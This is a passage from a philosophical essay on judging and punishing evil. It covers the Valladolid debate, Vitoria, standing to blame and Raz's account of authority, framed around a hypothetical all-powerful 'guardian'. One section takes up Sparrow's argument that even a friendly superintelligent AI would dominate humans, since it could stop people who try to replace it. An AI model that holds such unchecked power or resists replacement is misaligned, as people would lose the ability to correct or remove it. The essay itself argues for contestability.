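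Webster, Vasturia and Saucier (2021), in *Demons with guns*, gave 302 Americans a supposed newspaper article about a shooting at a shopping mall. In some versions, the shooter had a brain tumour, and a neuroscientist explained how it might have affected his behaviour. In others, his brain scan was normal. On the whole, readers who learned of the tumour recommended less punishment. But strong believers in pure evil tended to favour harsh punishment with or without the tumour, as Reynolds (2021) reports in *People who believe in pure evil support harsher punishments for perpetrators*. When Webster (2026), in *How Belief In Pure Evil Relates to Perceptions and Punishment*, asked 197 students about a devout Christian or a devout Muslim shooter, the shooter's religion made no difference either, and believers in pure evil were harsher to both.

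These studies do not establish that the belief causes the harshness. Reynolds notes that people who already want to punish may adopt the belief to justify it. The studies also leave open whether purely evil people exist. Someone might sensibly ignore the tumour because a man who shoots strangers is dangerous whatever the cause, but that would be a reason to confine him, hardly to execute him. A guardian that treated every wrongdoer as purely evil could make the same mistake for years, because it would have already decided that nothing it learned about a person could count in his favour.

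### Ridding the world of evil

At a service in Washington three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush called them "deliberate and massive cruelty". He said that America had a responsibility to answer them and to "rid the world of evil" (White House, *Remarks by the President At National Day of Prayer and Remembrance Service*, 2001).

The goal of ridding the world of evil has all the faults of the goal of ridding a town of fibs. Nobody could tell when America had achieved it, or agree on whom to fight. Six days after speaking of it at a memorial service, Bush gave Congress the more limited aim of finding, stopping and defeating every terrorist group of global reach. It is unfair to read a memorial speech as a military plan, but critics thought the language of evil affected how Americans reasoned about what came next.

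In *The Abuse of Evil* (2005), the philosopher Richard Bernstein describes a clash between a mentality that looks for absolutes, moral certainty and a simple division of the world into good and evil, and one that questions all of these. He recommends "pragmatic fallibilism", which means acting on one's beliefs while accepting that any of them may be wrong and that others may criticise them. Leezenberg notes that he had earlier described the September 11 attacks as the epitome of evil in our time. But Bernstein objected to using the word "evil" to end arguments that people still needed to have, such as who was responsible and whether a particular war would help.

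Religion Online's *Moral Clarity After 9/11* makes a similar complaint while defending the concept of evil. It argues that Bush's rhetoric was stifling because he used the word in place of an explanation, when it should prompt people to look for one. His rhetoric also treated evil as something that exists only outside us. Osama bin Laden's statements were similar in some ways. According to Leezenberg, bin Laden blamed the United States for economic oppression, racial inequality and much else. He then held ordinary Americans responsible because they elected their government and paid taxes, and concluded that they were legitimate targets. Bush and bin Laden were each sure that the other side was wicked, so certainty cannot be what distinguishes them, though it doesn't follow that they were equally right or equally wrong.

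Bernstein denies that people need absolutes to fight their enemies decisively, and ordinary life supports him against the objection that fallibilists will hesitate when they most need to act. A surgeon who knows that her diagnosis might be wrong still operates on a burst appendix. But she also checks the patient's name and prefers a reversible operation, if there is one. A guardian with the same attitude would stop an attack at once but be slow to do anything it could not undo.

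The American response to the attacks shows why this matters. The United States held about 780 men at Guantánamo Bay and released most of them without charging them with a crime. Many had spent years in prison on evidence that nobody tested in court, though their release does not prove that they were all harmless. The political scientist Alan Wolfe calls excesses of this kind "counterevil", which he defines, according to Kirkus Reviews (2011), as a determination to inflict uncalled-for suffering on those "presumed or known" to have inflicted it on you. Because this includes people who are only presumed guilty, some of those who suffer may have done nothing.

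### Who may blame whom

Suppose now that the guardian makes no mistakes, and it reproaches a man for stealing a neighbour's purse. He might accept that he did wrong and still ask what right the guardian has to complain.

G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher at Oxford, discussed replies of this kind in "Casting the First Stone" (2006). He had heard an Israeli ambassador say on British radio that no grievance could justify deliberately killing innocent civilians. Cohen did not try to show that such killings were justified. He asked whether this speaker was in a position to condemn them, and he distinguished two replies that may discredit a critic without refuting the criticism:

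- Hypocrisy: the critic has done the same thing, or something worse.
- Complicity: the critic shares responsibility for the very act he condemns, for example because he ordered it, helped with it or left the other person no reasonable alternative.

Philosophers usually add a third reply, that the critic is meddling in something that is none of their business. If a woman forgets her husband's birthday, he may reproach her, but a stranger who overhears them on a bus should probably keep quiet. This reply becomes weaker as the wrong becomes more serious, and few people would call a stranger a meddler for condemning a murder.

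R. Jay Wallace, an American moral philosopher, argued in 2010 that hypocritical blame is wrong because it violates people's equal moral standing. Everyone has an interest in avoiding blame because it is unpleasant to receive. A person who blames others for lying but excuses his own lies treats his own interest as more important than theirs. On this account, a critic does not need a clean record. A former thief who blames himself as severely as he blames a pickpocket claims no special protection from blame, so he can criticise the pickpocket without hypocrisy.

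In "The Standing to Blame" (2013), Macalester Bell rejects the whole idea of standing. She thinks that a hypocrite's blame can still be apt. It may correctly identify a fault, help the wrongdoer to see it, and show other people that somebody objects. We can blame the hypocrite for his own fault, but it does not cancel the other person's. If a greedy landlord accuses a moneylender of exploiting the poor, the moneylender ought to consider whether the accusation is true.

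Wallace and Bell may both be right, because blame has more than one purpose. People who blame someone often demand an apology or an explanation, and a hypocrite seems badly placed to demand either. But a hypocrite's criticism may still be true, and a wrongdoer who only points out the hypocrisy has not answered it.

An agent that deliberately allows some evils for the sake of their benefits is complicit in them, and so loses some of its standing to condemn the people who commit them. Suppose a town's guardian lets forty thefts happen each year because they keep people alert, and then lectures the thieves. Each thief could reply that the guardian knew what he was going to do, could easily have stopped him and wanted the theft to happen. The thief is still guilty, but the guardian is poorly placed to condemn him, and the victim has a complaint against both.

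Someone's own wrongdoing may limit his standing to reproach others, though it limits his standing to help their victims much less. If one burglar sees another about to stab a householder, he may knock the knife away, and his own burglaries don't give the attacker a right to carry on. Complicity may even strengthen the duty to intervene. For example, a man who sold the attacker the knife has more reason than a passer-by to try to stop him.

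### The debate at Valladolid

An agent that has lost its standing through hypocrisy can sometimes regain it by admitting its faults. Jurisdiction is different, because even a faultless agent may have no authority over the people it wants to judge. Spaniards argued about this in the sixteenth century, after Spain had conquered large parts of the Americas and defenders of the conquest claimed that it had saved people there from human sacrifice.

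In 1550 Charles V, Holy Roman Emperor and king of Spain, ordered new conquests to stop while a panel of theologians and lawyers considered whether they were just. The panel met at Valladolid that year and again in 1551. It heard Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a scholar who had translated Aristotle and never visited America, and Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican friar and former bishop of Chiapas, who had spent decades there.

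Sepúlveda gave four main reasons for making war on the Indians, as both men called them. He argued that idolatry and human sacrifice were grave sins that deserved punishment, and that the Indians were barbarians and, in Aristotle's phrase, natural slaves, who ought to obey wiser people. He also argued that war would make it easier to preach Christianity and would save the innocent people whom the Indians would otherwise sacrifice.

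Few people today would accept the first three reasons, but the last is still serious. Sepúlveda claimed that more than 20,000 people a year had been sacrificed in New Spain, the territory around Mexico. At that rate, ending the sacrifices would have saved 600,000 lives in the roughly thirty years since the conquest. He thought the conquest had killed no more people than the priests used to sacrifice in a single year.

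Las Casas had several replies, and they correspond quite closely to the limits on the guardian.

On jurisdiction, he replied that neither the Spanish king nor the pope had authority to punish unbelievers for what they did in their own countries. A ruler may punish people who live in his territory, owe him allegiance or commit crimes there, and none of this was true of the Indians before the Spanish came. Spain therefore had no right to punish them for their sacrifices, even if these were terrible sins.

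He also thought the Indians' mistake was understandable. They believed they owed God the most valuable thing they had, human life, and everyone they respected told them so. He argued that without Christian revelation they could not easily have known better, and that nobody could expect them to abandon their religion because armed strangers told them to. The sacrifices were still deadly, but this is a reason to think that the people who performed them were mistaken rather than wicked.

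Las Casas replied that a war to rescue the victims of sacrifice would kill more innocent people than it saved. He accepted that the Church has a duty to protect the innocent, but argued that soldiers who burn a city cannot separate the children from the priests who might have sacrificed them. He thought it better to let a few innocent people die than to kill a great many. He also denied that the Indians had sacrificed 20,000 people a year, or even fifty, and said that the Spanish had sacrificed far more to greed, which he called their goddess.

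Neither man's figures were reliable. Archaeologists have dug up more than 600 skulls from a single skull rack in Mexico City, which makes fifty victims a year look too low but does not confirm Sepúlveda's 20,000. His figure for the war was certainly wrong, since the 1521 siege of the Aztec capital alone killed tens of thousands of people. The dispute shows how easily an intervener can justify itself with numbers that nobody can check. Spain was also burning heretics at the time, so it could be accused of hypocrisy when it condemned killing for religious reasons.

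The panel left no known verdict, and both men claimed to have won. Conquests resumed, although a royal ordinance of 1573 required officials to call them "pacifications".

### Vitoria on rescue and punishment

Francisco de Vitoria, a theologian at the University of Salamanca, had taken a position between these two about ten years earlier in his lectures *De Indis* (1539). He argued that the Indians truly owned their lands and had legitimate rulers, and that neither the emperor nor the pope was lord of the whole world. He concluded that Christian rulers could not punish the Indians for their sins, even with the pope's permission, or make war on them for refusing to become Christians.

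But Vitoria allowed the Spanish to use force to protect innocent people from human sacrifice. Their right to do so came from the victims, not from any authority over the Indians, because anyone may defend an innocent person from an unjust death. He added that this right held even if all the Indians accepted the custom and did not want the Spanish to help, since people have no right to hand over themselves or their children to be killed.

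In an earlier lecture, he had also argued that once the sacrifices stopped, the Spanish could not use them as an excuse to continue the war or take the Indians' land. By this standard, rescuing victims could not have justified the Spanish empire, which kept the land for nearly three hundred years.

Vitoria and Las Casas agreed that Spain had no right to punish, and they disagreed mainly about whether it could rescue people by force. Las Casas had the better argument about the war Spain fought, but Vitoria's principle that force may be used to rescue people may still be right where the rescue harms nobody else. Suppose the people of the next town drown a child every spring to please the river. The guardian could swim out and take the child home without ruling the town, punishing the priests or doing anything to the believers on the bank. Burning the town down to save one child a year would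 be much harder to defend.

Vitoria's remark about consent is less convincing when the only person at risk is an adult who has freely chosen the danger. A small child cannot consent to drowning. But if a woman insists on fasting for religious reasons until she is seriously ill, it is not obvious that a stranger may force-feed her, even if the stranger is right that the fast will do her no good.

### A friendly master

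The townspeople could vote to give the guardian jurisdiction. But a guardian powerful enough to stop any wrong may also be powerful enough to ignore the next vote.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, makes this objection to superintelligent AI, which is a machine far more capable than people in almost every field. Many researchers who worry about such machines try to ensure that they would be friendly, meaning that they would care about human interests. Sparrow argues that even a friendly superintelligence would leave people unfree. He compares people living under one to pets. A dog with a kind owner may be able to go anywhere in the house, but only as long as the owner allows it.

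His argument uses the political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination. One agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily with some of the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the agent to consider the interests and opinions of the people it affects. Domination requires only the capacity to interfere in this way, so a master dominates his slave even if he never gives him an order.

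Pettit thinks a government can have power over its citizens without dominating them, if they can challenge its laws and it has to give way when it cannot justify itself. Sparrow says such power is "hostage to reason". If the townspeople couldn't stop the guardian when it refused to listen, they would depend on its goodwill, even while it asked them what they wanted, listened carefully and did it. Pettit's "eyeball test" is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. The townspeople might fail it, because each of them would have a reason to keep the guardian happy.

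Sparrow argues that even a guarantee that a machine will never turn against people would not make them free if it could still hurt them should it ever want to. It would have to be unable to act against their interests, presumably because its makers had made it impossible for it to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine with such a limit would be a genuine agent. Fixing its motives permanently would also make permanent any mistake its makers had made about people's interests. The God Machine's permanent lists, which no elected assembly could change, have the same fault.

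This is a strong argument that the guardian's power is bad for people even if the guardian never misuses it. It does not prove that this harm always outweighs the good the guardian does. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should accept such a master, though he thinks they should see the prospect as a threat. If half the town would otherwise die in a massacre, many people would rather be unfree and alive. But they would have a reason to accept the least powerful guardian that could prevent the massacre, and to keep some way of getting rid of it afterwards.

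### When people should do as they are told

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz had a more favourable view of agents who know better. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that authority exists to serve the people under it. His normal justification thesis is, roughly, that a person usually has legitimate authority over someone who would do better at following the reasons that already apply to him by accepting that person's instructions than by trying to follow those reasons directly.

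For example, you have a reason to take a safe dose of your medicine, and you are more likely to do so by following a pharmacist's instructions than by working out the dose yourself. Her instructions replace your own calculation. If you weighed them against your other reasons instead, you would lose the benefit of her knowledge.

On this account, authority is limited to particular matters. The pharmacist has it over your pills but not over your diet or your politics. Raz also thought that in some matters, deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly. The guardian might know better than a young man does whom he should marry, but it would not therefore have the authority to choose his wife.

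Raz and Pettit ask different questions, so they can disagree about the same guardian. If the guardian knows far better than the townspeople which dams will burst, Raz's account implies that it has authority over them about dams and that they should follow its orders. On Pettit's account, it would still dominate them if they could not overrule it.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that passing Raz's test does not by itself give anyone a right to be obeyed. Suppose a retired banker lives next door and you would save more money if you did whatever she told you. You would have a good reason to follow her advice, but she would have no right to demand that you do, or to punish you if you didn't. Likewise, the guardian may be wise enough that listening to it is sensible and still have no right to give orders.

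Another difficulty with applying Raz's test to judgements of wickedness is that it compares the guardian with the townspeople, not with any absolute standard. Suppose the townspeople judge their neighbours correctly only 80 per cent of the time. Out of the same 10,000 people, they would suspect 80 of the 100 wicked ones and 1,980 innocent ones, so 96 per cent of their suspects would be innocent, compared with 84 per cent of the guardian's. The townspeople would do better to trust the guardian than themselves, but better still to banish nobody on the basis of either's suspicions.

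Raz's account also applies better to a guardian that gives instructions than to one that jams locks. People can disobey an instruction if they think it mistaken, as those who hid escaped slaves did. A guardian that jams a lock isn't asking anyone to obey, so it needs some other justification, and the most promising one is that it is protecting somebody.

### Protecting a victim without judging the attacker

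The guardian might say that it doesn't need to judge anyone. When a man raises an axe over his neighbour, it can hold his arm without deciding whether he is wicked, mad, drunk or provoked. Most legal systems similarly let a person use reasonable force against an attacker without first judging his character, even if the attacker is a sleepwalker who deserves no blame.

This reply mostly answers the problem of standing, because a hypocrite who grabs the axe is not blaming anyone and so needs no entitlement to blame. It also partly answers the worry about jurisdiction, since Vitoria's right of rescue comes from the victim and not from authority over the attacker. But the guardian must still count the harm that a rescue does to others, as Las Casas insisted. And if the victim is a competent adult who understands the danger and tells the guardian to go away, the guardian can no longer claim to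 be acting for him.

A guardian that ignores a man's character can still make mistakes, because it has to judge what he is doing. A man who appears to be attacking someone may be chopping wood, rehearsing a play or defending himself, and holding his arm while he defends himself could get him killed. Suppose the guardian watches a million encounters a year, of which 100 are real attacks, and judges 99.9 per cent of the encounters correctly. It will stop nearly all the attacks, but it will also interrupt about 1,000 harmless encounters, so about ten out of eleven of its interventions will be mistakes.

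That share is even higher than the 84 per cent for the test of character, but it seems much easier to accept. If a mistaken grip on the arm does 1 unit of harm and a real attack does 100, the guardian causes 1,000 units of harm and prevents about 10,000. A man it wrongly stops can explain himself and go back to his firewood, which he couldn't do if the guardian had wrongly banished him for his character, let alone killed him. Judging acts as they happen lets an agent use gentler methods and find out about its mistakes sooner, though it does not necessarily make the agent more accurate.

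The earlier the guardian intervenes, the less of this advantage it keeps. It can see an axe in the air, but if it stops the man from buying the axe, or locks him up because he will probably want one next year, it is predicting his actions from what it thinks he is like. Punishment that goes beyond protecting people, and any attempt to improve his character, also rely on a judgement of what he is like. For any of these, the guardian would need the verdict it claimed to do without, and the standing and jurisdiction to act on it.

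The reply does not answer Sparrow's objection. A guardian that can hold any arm in the town can also hold the arms of people who want to replace it. It might never do so, but the townspeople would have only its word for that. A public list of what it may stop and a court to hear complaints about it would help, but only if someone other than the guardian could enforce the court's decisions. The guardian would have to give up some power for that, and might then fail to stop some murders it could have stopped before.
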